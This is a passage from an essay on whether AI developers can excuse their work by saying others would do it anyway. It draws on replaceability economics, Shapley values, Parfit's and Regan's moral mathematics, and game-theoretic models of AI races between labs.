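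The sum of individual effects can also be larger than the joint effect. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and a project that needs $2,000 would produce 15 units of good. If both give, each gift is necessary, so each person has a counterfactual effect of 15, and the two effects add up to 30. Training a frontier model is partly like this, because it needs money, chips and skilled people, and whoever supplies any one of these could claim credit for the whole model. Christiano objected to this kind of double counting in his critic's way of giving credit.

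Adding up individual effects understates the joint effect when agents can replace one another, but not when they need one another. Anyone who says that someone else would do it anyway is assuming that developers can replace one another, so they can't add up each developer's small effect and treat the total as the effect of the whole field.

### When the substitutes run out

The same thing happens to a replacement rate. Suppose a lab that loses an engineer finds an equally good replacement nine times in ten, so that one resignation removes a tenth of a post on average. If 1,000 engineers resign together and only 300 people outside the field can do the work, at least 700 posts will stay empty, rather than the 100 that the individual rate would predict. The rate can hold for about the first 333 resignations, but every post vacated after that goes unfilled. The total could exceed 700 because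 some of the 300 may turn the job down, perhaps for the same reasons that made the others leave.

80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to know how replaceable they are should ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them, which is sensible advice for one applicant. But a recruiter with two good candidates in reserve could truthfully tell each of a thousand applicants that the employer would hire one of those two instead, even though two people could not replace all thousand.

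Economists would analyze replacement using supply and demand. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), one more person willing to work in an industry lowers pay there very slightly, so employers create jobs and some other workers go elsewhere. If, for each small fall in pay, employers create d jobs and s workers leave, the industry grows by d/(d + s) of a job. When someone resigns, pay rises a little and newcomers make up s/(d + s) of the lost post. This fraction is the replacement rate, and it is one half if employers and workers respond equally strongly.

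The post's guess is that a new entrant to a licensed profession with a fixed number of places adds almost no jobs, because someone else would have had the place. In banking or consultancy, where people can easily move to and from other work, each entrant probably adds less than half a job. In charities the number may be between a half and one, because people who want to work there don't leave over small changes in pay. In very specialised jobs, where the employer hires anyone good enough, it is close to one.

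One more person looking for work may have no effect on a market, because a firm doesn't redo its budget for one person, though it would respond to a thousand. The post argues that if a thousand workers have an effect and one usually has none, then one worker has a thousandth of the effect on average, because that worker will occasionally be the one who makes a firm reconsider. A small contribution therefore shouldn't be counted as zero. But this averaging works only if the worker is as likely as anyone else to make that difference. In the ten-lab example, a lab that knows the other nine are staying also knows that its own departure is worth 1.1 months, not the 9.6 that averaging would give.

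The fraction s/(d + s) is the same for one resignation or a thousand only while the slopes stay constant. The slopes change once everyone willing and able to do the work has joined and higher pay attracts nobody else. For some frontier work, that point may not be far off. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the competition for AI staff in China, a headhunter says that only about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a model. A researcher at a large company says that the minimum pay an ordinary researcher would accept rose from over one million yuan a year to over two million in twelve months. Pay would not have to double if good substitutes were plentiful. According to the report, people who change employers also take their training recipes with them, so in time more people learn to do the work. The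 limit of 300 in the example therefore applies to this year and matters less over ten years.

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) measured replacement directly by comparing about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody had. The firms that had lost a worker hired an average of 0.40 extra workers in the year after the death, then another 0.23 and 0.08 in the next two years. Their employment was lower by 0.34 of a worker in the first year and 0.12 in the second. After that the gap was too small to detect.

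A defender of the replaceability argument can fairly point to that recovery, but it took a couple of years, which matters to someone who fears acceleration. Jäger and colleagues also estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, and more where few people have the skill. Each replacement costs more the faster a firm is hiring, so a firm that loses twenty people at once pays more per hire than a firm that loses one. The deaths came one at a time, across a whole economy and almost three decades, in firms with fewer than 30 staff, so even a perfect estimate from them would not show what happens when half a profession leaves at once.

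The German figures also count a post as filled when someone arrives from a competitor, which may then have a vacancy of its own. Since moves between labs don't enlarge the field, a lab can replace everyone it loses even if the field replaces hardly any of the people who leave it.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that stay together. When one engineer leaves, the rest of the team can teach the replacement where everything is and what has already failed, but if the whole team leaves together, nobody is left to teach the replacements.

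Scaling up from one person can also exaggerate a joint effect. Heckman, Lochner and Taber, in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, simulated a $500 increase in the American subsidy for college tuition. If graduates' pay stayed the same, attendance would rise by 5.3%. But extra graduates push graduate pay down, which discourages other people from attending, and when the simulation includes this effect, the rise is only 0.46%. An engineer who assumed that 1,000 resignations would leave 1,000 posts empty would make a similar mistake, because the labs would raise salaries and attract new people. A replacement rate corrects for this, but it becomes inaccurate when too few people are left to recruit.

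The substitutes need not be people. Dario Amodei has said that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. If models can take over more of the research as well, a lab could cover for departing engineers by running more copies, and 300 would no longer be the limit. The lab would instead be limited by its chips and the people who decide what to run on them. That weakens the case that a mass resignation of programmers would stop a lab. It gives much less support to the labs' own version of the argument, since a lab that stops also stops running its models on its own research.

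*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that some researchers continue work that worries them because they feel powerless to change its course alone, though they might change it together. If substitutes are scarce, those researchers are right that they can't change it alone but might together.

### Dividing up the total

If counterfactual effects don't add up to the joint effect, one response is to find a measure that does. The usual candidate is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide what a group produces among its members. If the members join one at a time, each one's contribution is how much the group's output changes when they arrive, which depends on who is already there. The Shapley value is a member's average contribution over every possible order of joining.

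The tenth lab in the example takes 120 months working alone. The first of the nine leavers to join it brings the date forward by 48 months, the next by 16, the next by 8, and so on down to 1.1 for the last. The labs are identical, so each is equally likely to join at any point in the order, and its average contribution is 86.4 months divided by nine, or 9.6 months. (Nine times the effect of one lab leaving alone is also 9.6 months, but that is a coincidence of this formula.) A lab's counterfactual effect, by contrast, is the 1.1 months it contributes when it joins last.

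The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total among a group's members that satisfies four rules. The shares must add up to the total. Members who contribute equally must get equal shares. If the group does two separate things, a member's share of the combined total must equal the sum of its shares of each. A member who never makes any difference, whoever else is present, must get nothing. Without this last rule, dividing everything equally would also qualify.

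Sempere, who admits to an enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship", argues that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. The Shapley value assigns each of the ten GPT-2 copiers a tenth of the damage, even though it would have happened without any one of them. It also removes the incentive to wait until others have committed and then claim the whole result. In some cases, people who follow it also do more good. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100, which fails if any of them is missing, or each do something worth 10 alone. If they maximise their counterfactual effect, they all choose the joint project, because each has an effect of 100 there, and they produce 100 in total. If they maximise their Shapley value, they work separately, because each has a share of only 5 in the joint project, and they produce 200.

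Scholars have also used this method to divide blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies it to the members of a group, and cites work by Ferey and Dehez on lawsuits in which the damage one party does depends on what earlier parties did. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists other such methods. But the 2019 paper also cites the philosopher Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, and it allows that the law may sometimes hold several people fully to blame for one outcome. If that is right, a group's blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among its members.

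The Shapley value also gives some odd answers as a measure of blame. Sempere considers a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The employer's share is 75, and each applicant's is 8.33. If the job is harmful and the employer is a frontier lab, the engineer who spends years building the dangerous model has the same share of the harm as each of the two applicants the lab turned down.

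The shares also depend on how organisations are divided into agents. In Sempere's example, a charity sends reminders that bring another 500,000 people to a government's vaccination clinics. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, though nobody has done anything differently. A lab could similarly shrink an engineer's share of a model by counting every department the model required as a separate agent.

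The main objection is that dividing credit does not tell one agent what to do. A reader of Sempere's post used the Alice and Bob example to show this, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to counting shares. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000. Alice can complete the project and produce 15 units of good, or give her money to something else that produces 10. Her share of the joint project is 7.5, so a simple use of the Shapley value favors the alternative, which produces 5 fewer units of good. Defenders answered that this misapplies the method, because Bob has already paid and should no longer count as a player. That seems right, but without Bob in the calculation, Alice's Shapley value equals her counterfactual effect.

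The labs face the same difficulty. Suppose each of the nine, by staying in the field, does safety work as valuable as five months' delay. A lab that leaves alone gains 1.1 months of delay and gives up work worth five, a net loss of 3.9. Its Shapley value is 9.6 months, which is more than five, so deciding by that value would lead it to leave anyway. If the nine decide together, they should all leave, but they can see that by comparing the joint gain of 86.4 months with the 45 they give up, without dividing the gain by nine.

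Others replied that real decisions are seldom as settled as Bob's. Funders repeatedly adjust to what other funders do, and labs watch each other at least as closely. A lab that leaves might therefore change what the rest do, which is a reason to include their reactions when calculating its counterfactual effect. On the figures above, if one lab's departure had a one-in-ten chance of leading the other eight to leave too, and otherwise changed nothing, leaving would on average be slightly better than staying.

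## Whether everyone can reason correctly and still bring about the worse result

On those figures, a lab that stays because the others are staying has done its arithmetic correctly. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether such reasoning is mistaken in some other way. Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. A week later the bandits feel uneasy about doing it again, until one of them argues that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, and the bandits leave believing that none of them has harmed anyone.

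Each bandit has still eaten a hundred of the villagers' beans. Glover held that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of a noticeable one, so the hundred tiny harms each bandit does add up to the loss of one lunch. The engineer with the job offer has a better excuse than the bandits. If one bandit had stayed at home, the villagers would have had a hundred more beans between them, whereas the engineer says that someone else would take the job and cause the same harm anyway.

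George, the chemist whose case MacAskill discussed, is in a position closer to the engineer's, because a keener rival will take the weapons job if he declines it. Williams makes the offer hard to refuse in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the family. Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they do overall, and they think it obvious that George should accept. Williams objects that they leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

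He also thought George would not do any good by setting an example, because George's decision would be too private and other chemists had probably made up their minds. These reasons apply less to frontier labs, as the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests.

An engineer who agrees with Williams can turn the job down without thinking about groups. But Williams's point, like the case of the hitman, doesn't depend on how many people are involved, so it can't explain what goes wrong when many people use the same excuse. And someone who cares only about outcomes will not accept it. The aggregation critique needs an argument that such a person would have to take seriously.

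### Parfit's moral mathematics

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, began by agreeing with the engineer. In his example, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them all out. You could join as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. You should save the ten, because they will die if you don't, while the other four can rescue the miners without you. Giving each rescuer credit for an equal share of the lives saved would wrongly favor joining, because your share would be twenty lives.

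In another version, you are needed on the platform because only four people are available, but you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you counted shares, your share of the hundred would be 25, so you would leave, and fifty more people would die than if you had stayed. Parfit concluded that people should compare the outcomes of their possible acts instead of counting shares. (Sempere's reader used the same objection against the Shapley value.) On Parfit's account, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, which is almost the same as step 4 of the engineer's reasoning.

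Parfit also added a principle that is less favorable to the engineer. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, so neither gunman harmed him in Parfit's sense, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that even if an act harms nobody by itself, a person can do wrong by performing it when it belongs to a set of acts that jointly do harm. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. That group includes X and Y but not someone uninvolved, such as Fred Astaire, even though the man would also have lived if all three had acted differently.

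This principle fits the ten people in Sempere's example who each release a copy of GPT-2. All ten would have to refrain to prevent the damage, so all ten are in the group. It fits the engineer less well, because the runner-up for the job has not built anything. We can say that the two of them do harm together only if we treat what the runner-up would have done as an act. George's rival is in the same position. The principle therefore suits labs that are all developing AI better than it suits people applying for a job at one of them.

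Parfit's principle is also hard to reconcile with his miners example. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* discusses the philosopher Eggleston's objection that if the gunmen act wrongly although neither changes anything, then taking part seems to matter in itself, which Parfit had denied when he sent the fifth rescuer elsewhere. The article defends the principle, arguing that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set without participation having any worth of its own. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, made the more practical objection that Parfit assumed an easy way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for one of them.

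A similar difficulty arises with groups that have more members than they need. Parfit held that someone who knows a group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. He did not make the same claim about groups of wrongdoers, which would have supported the engineer's argument.

Parfit had abandoned the principle by the time he wrote *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft in which he said "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the gunmen act wrongly together, although neither does so individually, judging by what actually happens. These claims are consistent, since a group can be strong even if each member is weak. Blame, however, depends on what each gunman had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. The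 case is harder if they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot. Labs that justify themselves by pointing to each other are claiming to be in this last position, though few of them can be certain what the others will do.

Parfit kept his view that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances or very small effects when they fall on very many people. He had adapted Glover's bandits into a harsher case, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the current on a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. In the draft, he suggested correcting this mistake by imagining all the effects of one person's act concentrated on a single victim. He held that the act is equally wrong whether its effects are spread out or concentrated.

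Bringing powerful AI forward by even a few days can have a large total effect. If someone's work brings it four days closer, which is about what Paul Christiano guessed of his own, and that AI then kills everyone, eight billion people lose four days each. That adds up to about 88 million years, or more than a million lifetimes of 80 years. The same multiplication applies to the good that AI might do, so a cure that arrives four days sooner is also worth a great deal.

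### Self-defeating theories and indeterminate ones

It is still an open question whether people who care only about outcomes can bring about worse ones by following their own principle. Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives each of them less well than if none of them had. Following a theory successfully means doing the available act that actually best achieves those aims, not just trying to.

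The theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves fails this test. In one of Parfit's examples, fishermen share a large lake. Each catches more if he doesn't limit his catch, whatever the others do. But if none of them limits his catch, the stock collapses and they all catch far less.

A theory that gives everybody the same aim cannot fail in this way. Suppose a group has brought about the best outcome it could. No member could have improved on it by acting differently, so every member has done what the theory asks. A group can therefore reach its best outcome without anyone disobeying the theory.

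If every lab wanted only what was best for the world, this might look like an answer to the aggregation critique. But Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had already shown how little the proof guarantees. Regan imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
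|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has done the best thing available, because not pushing would have reduced the result from 10 to 0. The same is true if neither pushes, because pushing alone would have reduced it from 6 to 0. In that case both have followed the theory perfectly, yet they end up with 6 when they could have had 10.

The two results are compatible. As Regan says, everyone must follow the theory for the group to get the best outcome, but everyone can follow it and still get a worse one. Regan and Parfit both call such a theory indeterminate, because a group can follow it and get either 10 or 6. Parfit says the theory fails to direct people towards the best outcome but doesn't direct them away from it.

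That is a milder fault than self-defeat, though one of Parfit's cases makes it look more serious. You and I each choose 1, 2 or 3. We get the best outcome if one of us chooses 2 and the other 3, the second-best if we both choose 2, and the third-best if we both choose 1. Every other combination is bad. If we both choose 1, we have both followed the theory, because neither of us could have improved the outcome by changing only our own choice. If we both choose 2, we get a better outcome even though we have both failed to follow the theory, because each of us should have chosen 3 given what the other did. Two people who reason correctly can therefore do worse than two who reason badly. The theory escapes the charge of self-defeat only because this is not certain to happen, since we could also have followed it with one of us choosing 2 and the other 3.

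The labs in the last section's example are in the same position as Whiff and Poof. Nine of the ten can leave, and each of the nine does safety work worth five months' delay if it stays. If several leave at once, the totals, in months, are:

| Labs that leave | Delay gained | Safety work lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 15 | −10.9 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 30 | −15.6 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 40 | −1.6 |
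| 9 | 86.4 | 45 | 41.4 |

If all nine labs are staying, one that leaves alone makes the outcome 3.9 months worse. If all nine have left, one that returns alone makes it 43 months worse, because its return removes 48 months of delay and adds five months' worth of safety work. Labs that want only the best for the world, and know all these figures, could therefore be correct to stay when all the others stay, and correct to remain out when all the others have left. Leaving does good only if at least six of the other eight labs leave too.

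In his draft, Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground. On a slope, any one person can improve the outcome by acting differently. In a flat valley, one person's change makes no difference. On a lower peak, anyone who changes alone makes the outcome worse, although there is a higher peak elsewhere. A person acting alone moves like a rook, along one side of the board at a time, and only a group can move diagonally, like a queen, because its members can change what they do together.

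Without the safety work, the ten labs would be on a slope, and any lab that wanted delay should leave. Sempere's ten copiers are in a flat valley, where one copier refraining alone makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Parfit thought that people in a flat valley should try for the better outcome if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. A lab whose presence does some good is on a lower peak, where leaving alone makes things worse, so trying for the better outcome is a gamble. If "better me than someone less careful" is true, it therefore changes the problem that all the labs face, as well as excusing one of them.

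### The person at the threshold

The averaging that 80,000 Hours applied to job markets is also a common reply to the whole puzzle. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, works it out for a shopper who buys a chicken. The butcher doesn't notice each sale, but orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. There is a 1 in 25 chance that the day's total number of buyers is an exact multiple of 25, and in that case one fewer purchase would have spared 25 chickens. So on average, buying one chicken causes one more chicken to be killed. Kagan points out that a buyer's effect depends on the day's total, not on being the 25th to buy. If exactly 25 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 buy, no single buyer could have prevented an order, not even the fiftieth.

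The argument depends on the shopper not knowing how many other chickens will sell. Kagan imagines a shopper who has proof that exactly 66 others will sell that day, and he concedes that this shopper can buy one without harming any chickens.

Even without such a call, a little knowledge can shrink the expected damage. Suppose one of Sempere's ten copiers thinks the number of others who will release GPT-2 is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. That copier then has a 1 in 10 chance of being the only one to release it, and so of causing all 10 million units of damage. The expected damage is 1 million units, a tenth of the total. If instead each of the other nine has a 50% chance of releasing it, independently of the rest, the chance that they all refrain is 1 in 512, and the expected damage drops to about 20,000 units. If each has a 90% chance, it drops to a hundredth of a unit.

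In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) criticizes the reply on similar grounds. Supply chains have slack, since shops throw away unsold stock and wholesalers smooth out their orders. A customer who knows this has no reason to think that the expected effect of one purchase is as large as the average effect, and it may be far smaller.

Kagan's reply also depends on every collective harm having a threshold somewhere. He argues for this with a torture machine that has a thousand switches, none of which is supposed to make a difference the victim can feel. If asked "Are you in pain?", the victim would say no with every switch off and yes with every switch on. The answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel.

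Julia Nefsky replied that this argument is too quick. It resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and yet the heap eventually disappears. Pain may have no exact starting point either. If there is no fact about which switch made the pain worse, there is no probability of having flipped that switch to multiply by the harm.

For AI, Budolfson's objection matters more than Nefsky's. A date can move by a week or an hour, and it is usually clear, at least in principle, whether it has moved. But the labs are rather like the shopper after the phone call, because they know roughly what most of their rivals are doing. A small donor or an engineer choosing a career knows much less about what others will do, so Kagan's averages are more useful to them.

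Probabilities help the labs in a different way, because what a lab should do depends on what it expects the others to do. Whiff should push if Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push, since 10 times that chance is then greater than 6 times the chance that Poof doesn't. Suppose one of the nine labs thinks the other eight will either all leave or all stay. Its own departure gains 43 months on balance if they leave and loses 3.9 months if they stay, so it should leave if it thinks the chance that they will leave is more than about 1 in 12.

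This depends heavily on the others leaving together. If each of the eight had an independent 50% chance of leaving, the lab would add only 4.2 months of delay on average by leaving and would lose five months' worth of safety work, so it should stay. A small chance that rivals will leave together can be a better reason to leave than a much larger chance that each will leave on its own.

### Deciding as a group

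It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Regan agreed, but denied that the theory makes it obvious. If Poof is not going to push, for whatever reason, then under the theory Whiff should not push either. Regan thought many defenders of the theory were relying on common sense without noticing.

Parfit answered that this is only a problem for theorists. People have to act on what they have reason to believe, not on all the facts. Each of the two has good reason to believe that the other will aim for the best outcome, because that outcome stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling had explained how people coordinate this way. Two strangers who must name the same side of a coin will usually both say heads.

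The outcome that stands out can be worse than the alternatives, as Parfit's own example shows. Two rescuers who cannot communicate must choose the same place out of three. They will save ten lives if they meet at either of the first two places, and nine if they meet at the third. They should both go to the third, because it stands out as the only place where they would save nine. Parfit also admitted that a convincing joker could make each person believe that the other would not aim for the best outcome, and then each would be right not to aim for it either. AI developers who are already racing hardly need a joker to make them believe this about each other, since the outcome that stands out among them is that everybody races.

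Regan's own solution, which he called co-operative utilitarianism, has two steps. You first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. Then you do your part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Regan proved that no theory consisting only of a rule of the form "do the act that..." can ensure that its followers, however few or many, jointly do the best they can. His theory can ensure this because it also specifies how they should decide.

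Under Regan's theory, all nine labs should leave if all of them are willing. If only eight are willing and the ninth is certain to stay, the eight should stay too, because the world would be 1.6 months worse off if they left. The hard part is finding out which labs are willing when each lab's willingness depends on the others'. Parfit thought the theory extremely complicated, and noted that Regan admitted it cannot fully explain how people manage to cooperate. Parfit offered to replace the second half of Regan's book with one sentence, saying that *we* act rightly if we produce the best outcome that we could.

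A duty of this kind belongs to the group, and it is unclear what any one member should do. Kagan asks whether each member inherits the duty, and which duty takes priority if it conflicts with the member's individual one. The two conflict in the lab example, because the nine together ought to leave, but each ought to stay if the others do. If a lab inherits the group's duty and leaves by itself, it makes the world 3.9 months worse off by following a plan that nobody else is carrying out.

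Parfit's book had a more usable proposal. Someone who has done the best they can alone may not have done enough. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better, and if they could have persuaded the group to do it, they ought to have done so. A single lab can act on this by trying to persuade the others. Even if staying is the best it can do alone for the moment, it can still be at fault for never having asked them.

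Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, gives a reason to think that asking might work. What the others will do depends partly on what they think they ought to do, so it is a mistake to treat their behaviour as fixed. Hayward concludes that people have reasons both as individuals and as members of a team, and that neither kind reduces to the other. This seems to describe the labs' predicament fairly, but it leaves open Kagan's question about conflicts.

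A last reply is that each lab should choose as if it were choosing for all of them. In one form this is Kant's test, which asks whether you could rationally will that everyone acted as you do. Every lab could use the replaceability argument and still pass this test by describing its policy as "carry on whenever stopping alone would achieve nothing". As Parfit points out, if your contribution would make no difference, you can rationally will that nobody contributes when they know that theirs would make no difference.

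Another form appeals to similarity. If Whiff and Poof think exactly alike, they will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 10 if both push and 6 if neither does, and both should push. Regan replies with a case where they get 3 if both push, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If they choose as one, they will both push and get 3. To get 4, two people in identical positions must act differently. They can do slightly better than 3 if each independently pushes with a probability of 80%. They then average 3.2, which is the most they can achieve without some way of telling themselves apart. Labs that choose alike would have the same problem if the best outcome were for one careful lab to continue and the other nine to stop.

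Real labs are not copies of each other, but their staff move between them and read the same arguments. If one lab finds the case for leaving convincing, that is some evidence that others will too, and on the figures above, a 1 in 12 chance that the others all leave would be enough to justify leaving. But the labs have different investors, and their leaders have made different promises, so they may decide differently. Choosing as if for everyone is dangerous when the others don't do the same, as when Whiff pushes alone and gets 0.

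### Ten labs with one aim, and ten with different aims

Suppose first that the labs want the same thing and agree about the facts. They can still get stuck, with all nine staying when all nine should leave. Kagan's appeal to averages does not help, since each lab knows what the others are doing. But the other replies all favor finding out who is willing to leave and leaving together. No one would need to enforce the agreement. Once all nine had left, none would want to return, because by its own standards returning would make the world 43 months worse off. But the plan fails if even one lab stays, and a lab might stay because it doubts the others will leave.

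Now suppose that each of the nine also wants a place at the frontier for its own sake, and values that place as much as 60 months of delay. Nobody else values it, and we can ignore the safety work to keep the sums simple. Even if the other eight leave, the ninth would add only 48 months of delay by following them, so it stays. All nine reason this way and stay. Each keeps a place it values at 60 months of delay, but would have preferred the 86.4 months they could have had by leaving together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here the principle that each lab should do what best achieves its own aims is collectively self-defeating in Parfit's sense.

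Most of the replies no longer work here. However likely a lab thinks it that the others will leave, staying is better by its own values. This is so even though the better outcome stands out, and a lab that pursues its own place is not one of Regan's willing cooperators. The labs would still be acting wrongly under Parfit's principle about sets of acts, since in 1984 he meant it for people who reject consequentialism as well as for those who accept it. A lab that chose as if for everyone would still leave, but a lab that cares mainly about its own place has little reason to choose that way. An agreement would also need enforcing, because a lab that broke it would give up 48 months of delay for a place it values at 60.

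A lab's reason for counting those 60 months need not be selfish. It might want only what is best for the world, and believe that its own safety work is worth 60 months of delay while its rivals' is worth nothing. It would then make the same calculation and stay. If all nine labs believe this about themselves, they share an aim but act as if they did not. The proof that a shared aim cannot defeat itself does not apply to them, because it covers only people who succeed in doing what is best, and these labs are mistaken about what is best. They need reliable evidence about each other more than they need enforcement.

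## Whether the labs are in a race that punishes restraint

People who say that AI labs cannot stop usually mean that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. The nine labs in the last example were in one, but only because each valued its own place at the frontier so highly. Racing can also destroy what the labs are racing for, and if that danger is great enough, even a lab that cares only about itself may do better to hold back.

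### One game at three levels of danger

Suppose two equally capable labs, A and B, can each race or hold back. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 60 to each. A race that ends safely is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and one that ends in catastrophe is worth nothing to either. A lab that races alone always wins, and when both race, each wins half the time. A safe race between the two is therefore worth 60 to each on average, the same as if both held back, so only the risk of catastrophe makes racing together worse.

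Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one lab races and 40% if both do. A lab that races alone has an 80% chance of getting 100, an expected payoff of 80, while its rival has an 80% chance of getting 20, an expected payoff of 16. If both race, each has a 60% chance of getting 60, an expected payoff of 36. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
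| A races | 80, 16 | 36, 36 |

If B holds back, A gets 80 by racing and only 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 36 by racing and only 16 by holding back. A should race either way, and so should B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with 36 but would get 60 if both held back.

This is the best case for the replaceability argument, because A doesn't need to predict what B will do. But A's restraint would still make a difference, because if B is racing, A doubles the chance of catastrophe by joining in. A gains 20 and B loses 44. A therefore can't say that B would have done the same harm anyway. It has to say that its own victory would be so much better than B's that the extra danger is worth it, which is the "better me than someone less careful" version of the argument. B believes the same about itself. A lab that gave both labs' payoffs equal weight would hold back, since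 they add up to 96 when only B races and 72 when both do.

Now suppose that racing is more dangerous, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if one lab races and 60% if both do.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 24, 24 |

A should still race if B races, because 24 is better than 10, but it should hold back if B does, because 60 is better than 50. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Like Regan's two people with buttons, the labs can get stuck at the worse of two stable results. Here the replaceability argument depends on predicting that the rival will race. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 58% likely to do the same.

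Finally, keep the risk from one racer at 50% but raise the risk from two to 90%.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 6, 6 |

A should now hold back even if it is certain that B will race, because a 50% chance of losing safely is better than a 10% chance of surviving a race it might win. So A can correctly predict that someone else will race and still have no reason to race itself.

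Two comparisons determine which game the labs are in. Against a lab that holds back, racing is better than holding back only if the risk from a single racer is below 40%. Against a lab that races, it is better only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe with two racers is more than a third of the chance with one. This second condition always holds if catastrophe isn't certain and the second racer adds no danger, which is the claim in the "my refusal changes nothing" version of the argument. If that claim is true, it justifies joining a race already under way, however dangerous, but not starting one against a lab that would have held back.

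In a fourth case, one lab racing brings a 20% risk and two bring 80%, so each lab wants to race only if the other doesn't. Each then has a reason to convince its rival that it will race no matter what, whether or not that is true.

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes a similar game in which only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe, so a second racer adds no risk. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game once the chance of catastrophe passes 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%. By their own estimates, they are in an assurance game if they think catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

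These break-even points don't depend on how bad it would be to lose. That matters because people often defend the race by describing life under a rival's AI. In the second game above, if losing were worth 0 instead of 20, A should still hold back whenever B does, but it would need to be more than 67% confident that B will hold back, instead of 58%.

Other models have the same three ranges. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which unsafe development is the only stable result when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 51%, and safe development is the only one above about 92%. Between those values, either can last. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, just as mine would change if the prize were larger, so they aren't estimates of how dangerous AI has to be for safe development to last.

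### Rival teams

The best-known model of an AI race leaves out the choice to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that every team is trying to build the first powerful AI and ask how many precautions each will take. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

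Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams will choose a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity, e, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. If the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because weak teams take more risks and a leader with a close rival reduces safety to stay ahead.

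This looks bad for labs founded out of distrust of existing ones. A new lab raises n, and the distrust that inspired it raises e. The founders would answer that they are more careful than the rest. The model can't be used to test this claim, because it assumes the same preferences for every team. However, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

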